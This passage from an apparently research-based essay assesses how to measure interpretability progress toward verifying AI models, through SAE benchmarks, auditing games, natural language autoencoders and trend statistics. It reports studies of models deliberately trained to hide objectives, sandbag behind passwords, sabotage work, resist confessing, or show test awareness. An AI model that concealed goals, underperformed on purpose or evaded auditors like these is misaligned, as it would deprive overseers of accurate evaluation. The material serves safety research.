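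Even a genuine faithfulness score of 1 would have limited value for verification, because a route that leads to harmful actions might be inactive on every test prompt. The circuit would then be perfectly faithful to the model's ordinary behaviour but omit the harmful route, so an auditor who studied it would see nothing wrong.

Automated explanation scores measure how good a feature's label is. A judge, which can be the same language model that wrote the label, uses it to predict which of some new texts will activate the feature, and the score is the judge's accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of about 84 per cent on a widely used DeepMind autoencoder, with little change when the measurement is repeated. But it also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on this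 score. A high, repeatable score may therefore have little to do with what the autoencoder learned in training.

Smith and colleagues show how much someone could inflate the average score. If activations are 4,000 numbers long and a dictionary has 100,000 features, 96,000 of the features could each respond to one particular pair of adjacent words while the other 4,000 copy the activation. Nearly every feature would then have a clear and accurate label, so the average score would be excellent, but all the information would be in the 4,000 features that nobody can read. They propose weighting each feature by how often it is active. That prevents this trick, but scores can still rise because the language models that write and judge the labels have improved, as they did greatly between 2023 and 2026.

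### Benchmark suites

If single measures mislead, using several at once seems sensible. Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench's eight measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design scored best on five of the eight measures.

Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later audited six of its current measures. He repeated each measurement on the same autoencoder to see how much the result varied by chance, and he tracked several autoencoders' scores, which should rise during training. He also made artificial activations by adding directions from a list of 16,384 he had chosen, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and checked whether the ones that recovered his directions best got the best scores. For comparison, he built a perfect autoencoder by copying his directions into it.

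Spurious correlation removal did badly as a measure. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then switch off the features most associated with gender and see whether the classifier gets better at recognising doctors. In Chanin's artificial version, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations, some autoencoders scored lower the longer they trained. Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation with true quality at its usual setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. The Matryoshka design had scored best on five measures, including these two, so its lead now depends on the other three.

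The remaining measures aren't very sensitive. When Chanin compared close variants of one design, only 7 of 34 scores separated them by more than chance. Four of the seven were reconstruction scores, and the DeepMind team had learned little from scores of that kind. In his artificial test, nearly every autoencoder scored more than 99 per cent on a popular measure based on probing, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If a researcher runs such tests once and picks the autoencoder with the best score, its lead may well be due to the random seed.

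Two other suites, MIB and AxBench, have the advantage of comparing autoencoders with completely different methods. MIB sets standard tasks for finding circuits and for locating the variables a model uses in a calculation. AxBench tests how well a method can steer a model towards a given concept. In the results published with MIB in 2025, autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons at locating variables. In those published with AxBench the same year, steering with autoencoders did worse than prompting the model and worse than ordinary steering vectors. An improvement on either suite would be meaningful evidence that the tools had got better. But because the designers chose the concepts beforehand, it would be stronger evidence that the tools can confirm a suspected problem than that they can find an unknown one.

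Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating any method along five dimensions, none of which they consider enough without the others.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers alter those parts? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of variance left unexplained |
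| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a prompt? | Overlap between features from repeated training runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Necessity and sufficiency scores |
| Human interpretability | Do the explanations help people predict or repair the model? | Errors fixed with an explanation, minus errors fixed without one |

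Stability deserves more attention than it gets. Chanin cites a study in which autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared about 30 per cent of their features. An auditor who found no dangerous features in one autoencoder would want to know whether a second would have contained any.

The five dimensions guard well against selective reporting, but they aren't enough to assess verification. Nearly all the formulas start from a known behaviour and prompts that produce it, and nobody has either for the most worrying kind of flaw. The last row comes closest to what an assessor needs, provided that the people without the explanation are allowed to use the best black-box tools rather than left to guess. The framework's thresholds also lack a firm basis, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and the human studies are expensive.

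### The missing answer key

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows what is really going on inside a large language model, which leaves nothing to check an explanation against.

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated the danger on a system that engineers understand completely, a simulation of the 6502 microprocessor from the 1970s. They studied it with standard methods from neuroscience while it ran three video games. In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time. Without certain transistors, *Donkey Kong* failed to start but the other games ran normally. Those transistors carried out simple general-purpose operations that only *Donkey Kong* happened to need, but a researcher who got similar results from a brain might have concluded that the cells were specific to that game. Jonas and Kording's other analyses also produced orderly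 patterns that failed to reveal how the chip processes information. Interpretability researchers use similar methods, including disabling parts of a model to test whether they are necessary.

One response is to practise on networks whose circuits are already known. InterpBench is a collection of small networks trained to implement circuits specified in advance, so anybody can check whether a tool finds the right one. With enough well-made examples, researchers could perhaps improve their tools by trial and error, as AI developers do with their models using capability benchmarks.

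Tests of interpretability tools on networks with known answers are hard to rely on. Researchers who train such a network realistically can't be sure it learned the procedure they intended, but if they force it to learn that procedure, the result may not resemble anything that ordinary training produces. Capability benchmarks mostly avoid this problem, because the answer to a maths problem is right or wrong however the model reached it. The difficulty may be solvable, and testing tools against known answers is still well worth doing, but a rising score on such a benchmark needs much more scrutiny than a rising score in mathematics.

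Chanin's artificial activations illustrate the trade-off. He can grade an autoencoder exactly because he built the data out of sparse directions, the structure autoencoders look for. Researchers are still trying to find out whether real models have that structure throughout. A measure that fails his test is probably bad, but a tool could pass it perfectly and still miss anything a real model represents differently.

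The model organisms used in auditing games are a compromise. Each is an otherwise natural network with a flaw that researchers added, so they know the answer to one question about it. The added flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one, so a tool could score well and still miss accidental flaws. A low score is more informative, since a tool that can't find planted flaws is unlikely to find better-hidden ones.

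### Why a slope needs units

An assessor will want to plot the chosen measure over time and read off the slope. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, explains why this often goes wrong with tests of AI capability. Most benchmarks are a mix of tasks, and the score is the fraction solved. If a model gains 20 percentage points on a set of 300 maths problems, the chart doesn't show whether it improved at mathematics generally or learned one technique that solved 60 similar problems.

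Tests of interpretability are just as vulnerable. Suppose 40 of the 100 flaws in a test involve a secret word. A new tool that reads secret words well could add 40 points to the score in one year and nothing over the next three. A chart of the scores would show a breakthrough followed by a stall, mostly because the test included so many flaws of one kind.

Lizka has more confidence in scores that estimate a real quantity, such as how much faster people finish a job with an AI's help. For interpretability, one such score would be the hours an investigator needs to find a flaw with and without a given tool. Another would be the detection rate for a clearly described family of flaws at a stated false-alarm rate.

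Even a detection rate needs careful interpretation, because the same gain in percentage points reduces risk by a larger proportion when the rate is already high. Suppose again that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous aim, and that the search never raises false alarms. If researchers improve the detection rate from 30 to 35 per cent, the chance of a dangerous aim after a clean result falls from 7.2 to 6.7 per cent. If they improve it from 90 to 95 per cent, the chance halves, from 1.1 to about 0.55 per cent. For certifying a model, plotting the share of flaws missed and counting how often it halves therefore makes more sense. Getting from 70 per cent missed to 1 per cent takes just over six halvings, and an assessor can check how many years each one has taken.

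Researchers can use scores without natural units to rank two tools roughly, or to mark a milestone such as the first time a tool exposes a certain kind of flaw that black-box methods missed. They can't use those scores to support a claim that progress has slowed by half.

### Whether proxy tasks crowd out understanding

The Google DeepMind team concluded from its experience that researchers should measure progress with proxy tasks. These are tasks they can measure today, where success should indicate progress towards the real goal. Examples include removing a model's awareness that it is being tested and extracting a hidden goal from a model organism. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the real goal.

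Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being good once people target it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any less explicit deception.

A deeper objection is that proxy tasks crowd out understanding. A commenter on the team's statement argued that important discoveries mostly come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another worry is that the contest with black-box methods is unfair, because research on a model's internals is slow and expensive, and black-box methods don't require it. If both have to compete on the same task, only the interpretability research that beats black-box methods will survive, whether or not anybody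 learned something from it.

The DeepMind team also gives an example of a project that might have gone nowhere if the group had insisted on a proxy task at the start. Christina Lu led the project under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in MATS, a research mentoring programme. Her group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" persona is, with no definite task in mind. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the persona, and only then developed tests based on it, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to jailbreak.

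Its reply is that a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism counts as a proxy task, even if it isn't a benchmark and has no obvious connection with safety. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which anyone can check. Researchers can choose a question out of curiosity, as long as they end with a test of this kind. The team recommends about two weeks of free exploration before looking for one, though it acknowledges that its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs.

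This seems reasonable as advice to researchers, but it removes much of the conflict by making the term very broad, since almost any careful experiment includes a falsifiable prediction. The team does say that the thing researchers are trying to understand should matter for the real goal. The confirmed prediction about refusal was good evidence of understanding something about refusal, but not that anybody could find an aim they didn't already suspect. An assessor should therefore keep separate records of confirmed predictions about mechanisms and of flaws exposed in blind tests, and should not let a good year for predictions make up for a bad year in blind tests.

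The objection about crowding out also applies less to an assessor than to a research manager, because a yearly blind test doesn't have to guide anyone's daily work. The test is probably a better measure if it doesn't, since researchers who never see the flaws beforehand can't tune their tools to them.

### Checking a measure before using it

Before accepting a measure as evidence about verification, an assessor should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

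- Would a perfect score make it more likely that the tool can confirm, find or rule out a dangerous aim, and is it clear which of the three?
- Where somebody can construct a perfect tool, does it get the top score, and does a random one score close to the bottom?
- Does the comparison include the best simple methods, black-box ones among them, with the same information and the same amount of time?
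- Does the score change less between repeated runs than it would in a year of real progress?
- Does the test contain kinds of flaw that the tool's developers have not seen?
- Do equal gains mean roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale? If not, the measure is good only for rankings and milestones.
- Can the assessor run old and new tools on the same models with the same judge, so that a gain must come from the interpretability method?

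## Building a trend from auditing experiments

Auditing games answer these questions better than any other experiment in the field. In an auditing game, a red team plants a flaw in a model and a blue team tries to find it. The blue team can use any tool, so researchers can test whether interpretability helps investigators who could also talk to the model. If the red team mixes in some harmless models, researchers can also measure how often the blue team raises a false alarm.

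If interpretability tools raised the share of planted flaws that investigators find in auditing games from 40 to 90 per cent over several years, that would be much stronger evidence of progress towards verification than an improved reconstruction score, even though such games can't certify a model.

### People and agents on one hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the auditing game that later ones have mostly built on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reuses its target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and describes how the red team made it. The model's hidden objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The red team wrote documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward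 models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and some harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The red team trained the model on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an investigator has to do more than notice these odd habits and must discover that the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward models.

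*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played found the objective. With so few teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic then gave the game to AI agents, language models that use a set of tools to carry out long investigations by themselves. Researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent without any new interpretability tool. Four independent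 attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. But the interpretability tool may also have worked by searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on a corpus that left out the documents about the Oxford study. A flaw that arose by accident may not come from any such documents. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents as well as test them, so the figures of 13 and 42 per cent may slightly overstate how well they perform.

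### Targets that resist and targets that don't

The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators ran a harder game, using models that hide what they can do (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Evaluators call this sandbagging, and it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team trained models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which anybody could use to confirm that the ability was still there. The final game had two sandbagging models and three harmless decoys. The red team also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours before it was allowed to train the models, and 80 more afterwards.

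After the first 160 hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and labelled all three decoys as sandbaggers. Calling every model harmless would have got three right. Taylor and colleagues blame the team's heavy reliance on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The sandbaggers imitated a weaker model too well for these methods, and the decoys' habits looked suspicious. Probes trained to detect deception did better, and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks. But they also flagged the decoys' double negatives, and the team couldn't tell which of the probes' results to trust.

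When the blue team could train the models, it found that one correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team's final answers were right for only two of the five models. The researchers later tried sparse autoencoders and other techniques on the models, but they already knew the answers, so they don't count the results as evidence that the blue team could have won. They also decline to estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models (the five here and five from a trial game).

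A month later an Anthropic researcher correctly classified all five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide what they did. The other two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the researcher used its reports to classify the models within two hours. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and used no white-box tools. The agent's own summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations were lost among thousands of others.

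A plot of these two games would show the score rising from 40 to 100 per cent between December and January. Most of that rise occurred because the first red team had trained its models to defeat the investigators, while the second had deliberately left its sabotaging models easy to catch.

### Fifty-six targets and one agent

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench because earlier games had so few targets. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and invented citations on AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, the harsher of which directly penalised confessions.

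The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always use ordinary chat with the model it is auditing, and in some audits it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another language model counts the audit as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools | Successful audits |
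|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 per cent |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with many prompts generated automatically | 58.0 per cent |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with many prompts generated automatically | 53.2 per cent |
| Chat and answers begun for the model, with many prompts generated automatically | 51.6 per cent |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3 per cent |

The first four rows use only inputs and outputs. The automatic prompts accounted for nearly all the difference. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three black-box techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat.

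The white-box tools were two kinds of steering vector, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, and the logit lens reads a middle layer's activation as if it were the model's final output. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat to 46.9 per cent. On models that had the same milder training but had learned from conversations, they changed the rate by less than a point. On the two groups with harsher training, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points. The four groups are the same size, so the average gain over chat was roughly zero.

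An interpretability tool can look much better on a single model. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which displayed features for AI governance and regulation. However, activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 audits, and two of the black-box tools each succeeded in 15. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so it was not an independent test of any of them.

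Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. A more capable agent might follow up that clue, which would raise the autoencoder's score without any advance in interpretability.

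AuditBench is limited as a measure of verification. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the results give no false-alarm rate, and allowing ten guesses makes success considerably easier than allowing one. Its figures have also changed between versions. Sheshadri and colleagues put the chat-only agent at about 37 per cent in a March 2026 summary, but the current paper gives 35.5 per cent. The difference is small, but someone who compared a starting figure from one version with next year's figure from another could mistake it for a change in the tools.

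### Activations described in English

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes up to a few hundred words about it. The reconstructor then has to recreate the activation from those words alone.

Untrained, the verbaliser writes nonsense, since it has never met an activation where it expects a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They have another Claude model summarise short texts, and they teach the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. At this stage the rebuilt activations explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. The main training then repeats a loop:

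1. Take an activation from the target, scaled to length 1.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description.
4. Measure the squared distance between each rebuilt activation and the original.
5. Make the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to small errors, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

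For example, suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor turns one description into (0.8, 0.6) and another into (0, 1). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, so training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the first description. By the end of training, the reconstructions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The training loop doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers rely on the supervised start, and a penalty for drifting too far from it, to keep the text in normal English. Some early runs without that start produced garbled text as reconstruction improved.

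Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) then returned to the 2025 game with the invented Oxford study, but used tools trained only on generic text. Without access to the target's training data, an agent with a verbaliser found the hidden objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without a verbaliser, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbaliser over the reply, and read in the output that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, with or without access to the training data, because they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected it to the model's other habits.

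The benefit of verbalisers depended on which training data agents could search. Verbalisers raised the success rate further when agents could search all of it. When agents could search only the part that contained the invented study, they found the documents almost at once, and verbalisers added nothing. Agents did better with that part alone than with all the data, because with all of it they spent their time searching the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause of misalignment.

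The result without training data is the strongest for interpretability in any of these games, because the tool revealed something that the agent could hardly have learned another way. But the success rate was only about one in seven, on a single model. The researchers also knew which layer to train the verbaliser on, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When verbalisers were trained on a later layer, their output didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or train several verbalisers.

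Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims. Given a text on Korean royal history, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not lower it. These findings cover only claims about the text, which anybody can check. Nobody has a comparable check for claims about what the model is thinking, and outside researchers have raised further doubts. Anthropic reads the descriptions for repeated themes and confirms anything important by another method.

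### Audits of models before release

Developers have also used white-box tools on real models, in which nobody has planted a flaw. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against test awareness, which cast doubt on a perfect test result. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers applied the same kind of steering vector at increasing strength across nine alignment tests. They also asked how often the model suspects it is being tested without saying so.

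To measure unspoken test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe them. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports unspoken awareness in 16 per cent of cases on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified (a well-known set of programming problems), and below 1 per cent in real conversations with users.

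The low rate in real use suggests that false alarms are uncommon, and the measure also changed as expected in experiments. It rose when researchers steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. But 26 per cent isn't an estimate of how often the model believed it was in a test. The grader has 50 chances to flag each response, so if it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5 per cent of responses by mistake. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, partly because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one test with another.

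One finding from the Opus 4.6 audit was more firmly confirmed. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to suspect that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

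Results like this show that the tools can be useful in practice, and they count as milestones. But we can't calculate a success rate from them, because nobody knows how many of Opus 4.6's problems the audit missed.

### Why the results form no single series

| Date | Investigator | Target | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Four human teams | Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective | Finding the objective | 3 of 4 teams |
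| July 2025 | AI agents, with training data | The same model | Finding the objective | 13 per cent alone, 42 per cent pooled |
| December 2025 | One human team | Two sandbaggers, three decoys | Classifying each model | 1 of 5, then 2 of 5 |
| January 2026 | One researcher and an agent | Three open saboteurs, two harmless models | Classifying each model | 5 of 5 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | 56 models with 14 behaviours | One right guess in ten | 35.5 per cent with chat, 58.0 with the best black-box tool |
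| May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, without training data | The model from March 2025 | Finding the objective, with a revised grader | 12 to 15 per cent with a verbaliser, under 3 without |

Of the three rows that share a target, the last is better read as an advance, because the 2026 agents worked without the training data that the 2025 agents needed. The percentages alone don't show this. They go from 75 per cent to 13 and then to between 12 and 15, and a reader who didn't know the details of the experiments could see a steep decline.

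Even the two agent experiments on the same target differ in almost everything else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different investigator model and a different scaffold, the program that gives an agent its instructions and tools, and they warn that their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also added a clause to the grader's instructions because the old grader gave too little credit to agents that found the answer in the model's internals rather than in its training data. The change seems fair, but it raises the scores of the tools whose progress an assessor wants to measure. This doesn't distort comparisons within the 2026 experiment, because the same grader marked every report. Across the two years, however, an assessor can't tell how much of a rise in scores comes from better tools and how much from more lenient grading.

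### Holding everything else fixed

The remedy is to change only the white-box tools and keep the investigating agent, scaffold, targets, grader, time limit and number of guesses fixed. The quantity to track is the gap in success between agents with only the best black-box tools and agents that also have white-box tools. AuditBench gave its agent one extra tool at a time, so it can't show whether an autoencoder or an oracle would have added anything to the black-box tool that scored 58 per cent. The most useful addition to AuditBench would be an agent with both kinds of tool.

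The agent will eventually have to change, if only because its developer withdraws the model. When it does, the assessor should run the old and new agents in the same round. Suppose the old agent exposes 50 per cent of flaws without white-box tools and 54 per cent with them, while the new agent exposes 60 and 70 per cent with the same tools. The gap has grown from 4 points to 10, but all six extra points come from the new agent using the tools better. That gain is useful to developers who need to audit a model, but the assessor should record it separately from progress in interpretability research and begin the new series at 10.

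Fixed targets also have a drawback, because researchers who see them every year will learn to find those particular flaws. One way around this is to keep most targets secret, add some new ones each year, and test both last year's and this year's tools on the new ones.

A like-for-like series can also cover earlier years, because old tools still work. AuditBench already contains a rough version of such a series. The same agent used the logit lens (2020), sparse autoencoders for language models (2023) and activation oracles (end of 2025) on the same models. The two older tools gave little benefit on any group of models, while activation oracles were among the two strongest white-box tools. This is weak evidence of improvement, though, because the other strong tool was a kind of steering vector, which is an older idea. Testing verbalisers in the same way looks feasible, since Fraser-Taliente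 and colleagues trained one for an open model with 27 billion parameters in a day and a half on 16 processors.

### How many audits a trend needs

Suppose investigators really do improve from exposing 40 per cent of flaws one year to 50 per cent the next. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of announcing a change when there is none, the number of independent audits needed in each year is about

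n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With 0.4 and 0.5, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 audits a year. For a rise of 7.5 points, the yearly rate that the earlier example required for tools to be ready by 2034, it gives about 680.

With 50 audits a year, the smallest change between two years that can be detected reliably is 2.8 × √(0.49/50), or about 28 points. A real gain of 10 points would be missed more than four times in five. Even if the two years had equal results, the true change could be anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 19, so a flat line based on that much data is not evidence of a stall. But a steady gain of 10 points a year would total 30 points after three years, and 50 audits a year would probably be enough to detect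 that.

Tracking the gap between success rates with and without white-box tools can take more audits, because both rates have their own error. If the assessor measures both afresh every year, detecting a 10-point change in the gap takes about 770 audits with the tools and 770 without them in each year, or 3,080 over the two years. If the assessor keeps everything except the tools fixed, the success rate without them stays the same. Any change in the gap then equals the change in the success rate with the tools, so 385 audits a year are enough again.

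Repeated audits of the same behaviour are not independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. AuditBench ran 16 audits on each of 56 models, or 896 for each set of tools. The chat-only agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 audits, but found another, deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. If the correlation between audits of the same behaviour is 0.3 (an assumed figure), the effective number of audits is 896 / (1 + 63 × 0.3), or about 45. An assessor who reuses the same behaviours each year avoids much of this problem by comparing each behaviour's results with its own earlier results, but the conclusion then applies only to those 14 behaviours. For conclusions about hidden flaws in general, adding new kinds of flaw is much better than repeating audits of the old ones.

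### Testing a curve on results it has not seen

People who fit a curve to several years of results tend to choose one that suits their expectations. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses a better method to study four measures of AI capability. It compares eight candidate curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early results and measured its prediction errors on later ones, then added one more result to the early group and repeated the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the results used for fitting.

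For example, suppose the gap due to white-box tools is 2, 4, 6 and 5 points in four successive rounds. A forecaster who expects no change would predict the average, 4.25, for the fifth round. A straight line fitted to the four results predicts 7. A cubic curve can pass exactly through all four, and it predicts −2. If the fifth gap turns out to be 9, the straight line's prediction is the closest and the cubic's is the furthest off, even though the cubic fit the earlier results exactly.

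Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single result, or a small block of them, would change which curve predicted best, and kept every curve that could plausibly have ranked first. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but did not give a precise rate. On the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models on that measure, so it may have had too little data to detect a change of pace.

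For auditing results, the candidates should include a flat line, a steady rise, and a flat line with a jump when a new kind of tool arrives, as verbalisers did in 2026. Before the results come in, the assessor should write down the candidates and how many rounds ahead their forecasts will be judged. Epoch AI wanted at least four or five results before it fitted anything. A yearly series that began at the end of 2026 would have its fourth result in 2029 and its first test of a forecast in 2030. Running a round every six months would bring that test forward to the end of 2028, but would require another 385 audits a year.

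## Counting how often and how fast headline results fail

Interpretability researchers have been making claims about the insides of models for years. An assessor can learn how reliable the field's results are by counting how many of those claims held up and how long the others lasted, without waiting for a yearly auditing series. A high failure rate would be a reason to discount new results, including encouraging ones. It would be weaker evidence of a stall, because a field can make many mistakes and still learn from them.

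### Choosing and dating the claims

The count is easy to bias, since people remember disputes better than quiet successes. An assessor should therefore fix the procedure first:

1. Choose the claims by a rule that ignores their fate, such as the five interpretability papers of each year with the most citations in their first six months. (Later citations won't do, because a public dispute attracts them.)
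2. Copy the main claim from the paper's abstract. Announcements and news reports often make it stronger.
3. Record the month when the claim first became public and the month of the first serious challenge, meaning a paper with a new experiment or proof that counts against it.
4. Class the outcome. A claim is overturned if its central point is false, and narrowed if it holds for fewer models, inputs or uses than it first seemed to. It is reconciled if a later account shows that it and a rival were each partly right. Otherwise it is standing.

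The last step takes the most judgement, and it is hard to do without following the disputes in some detail.

### Two accounts of one small network

Suppose a network receives two reorderings of five objects and has to output the single reordering that results from applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians understand this task completely, and a network with one hidden layer can learn to give the right output for every input.

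Chughtai, Chan and Nanda claimed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (February 2023) that such networks turn each reordering into a matrix, a grid of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices corresponds to doing one reordering after the other, so the network can multiply them and look for the answer whose matrix matches the product.

That December, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup exactly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron adds a number that depends on the first reordering to a number that depends on the second. The two cancel out when the combined reordering puts a certain object in a certain place. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the answer. The team altered the network in various ways, and the effects fitted this account. But they wrote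 that, even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They reasoned that anyone who really understands a network should be able to prove something about it faster than by trying every input. They used an explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly, and calculated the right answer's lead over the others in that network. Then they calculated the most that this lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 5 and can shrink by at most 3, the real network must answer correctly. If it could shrink by 8, the calculation doesn't show whether the real network answers correctly.

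Researchers trained 100 networks, all of which answered every question correctly. Using the explanation by Stander and colleagues, they could guarantee an accuracy of only 0 per cent for every network. Using a new explanation, they could guarantee 50.4 per cent on average, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for the rest. When the researchers examined the networks with a guarantee of 0, they found that many didn't follow the new explanation either.

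Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier alterations on a network that could not work in the way Stander and colleagues had described, and the results pointed in the same direction. The experiments that had seemed to support the account would therefore have come out much the same if it had been false.

Both earlier teams had nevertheless described the individual neurons correctly. Every network Wu and colleagues examined had the properties each team had noticed, and the new explanation implies those properties. It also solves a puzzle from the original results, where networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. Under the new explanation, the first kind needs 25 neurons and the second needs 100. Wu and colleagues have reconciled the two teams' findings only partly, since they claim to understand only about half of their networks.

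### Clocks and pizzas

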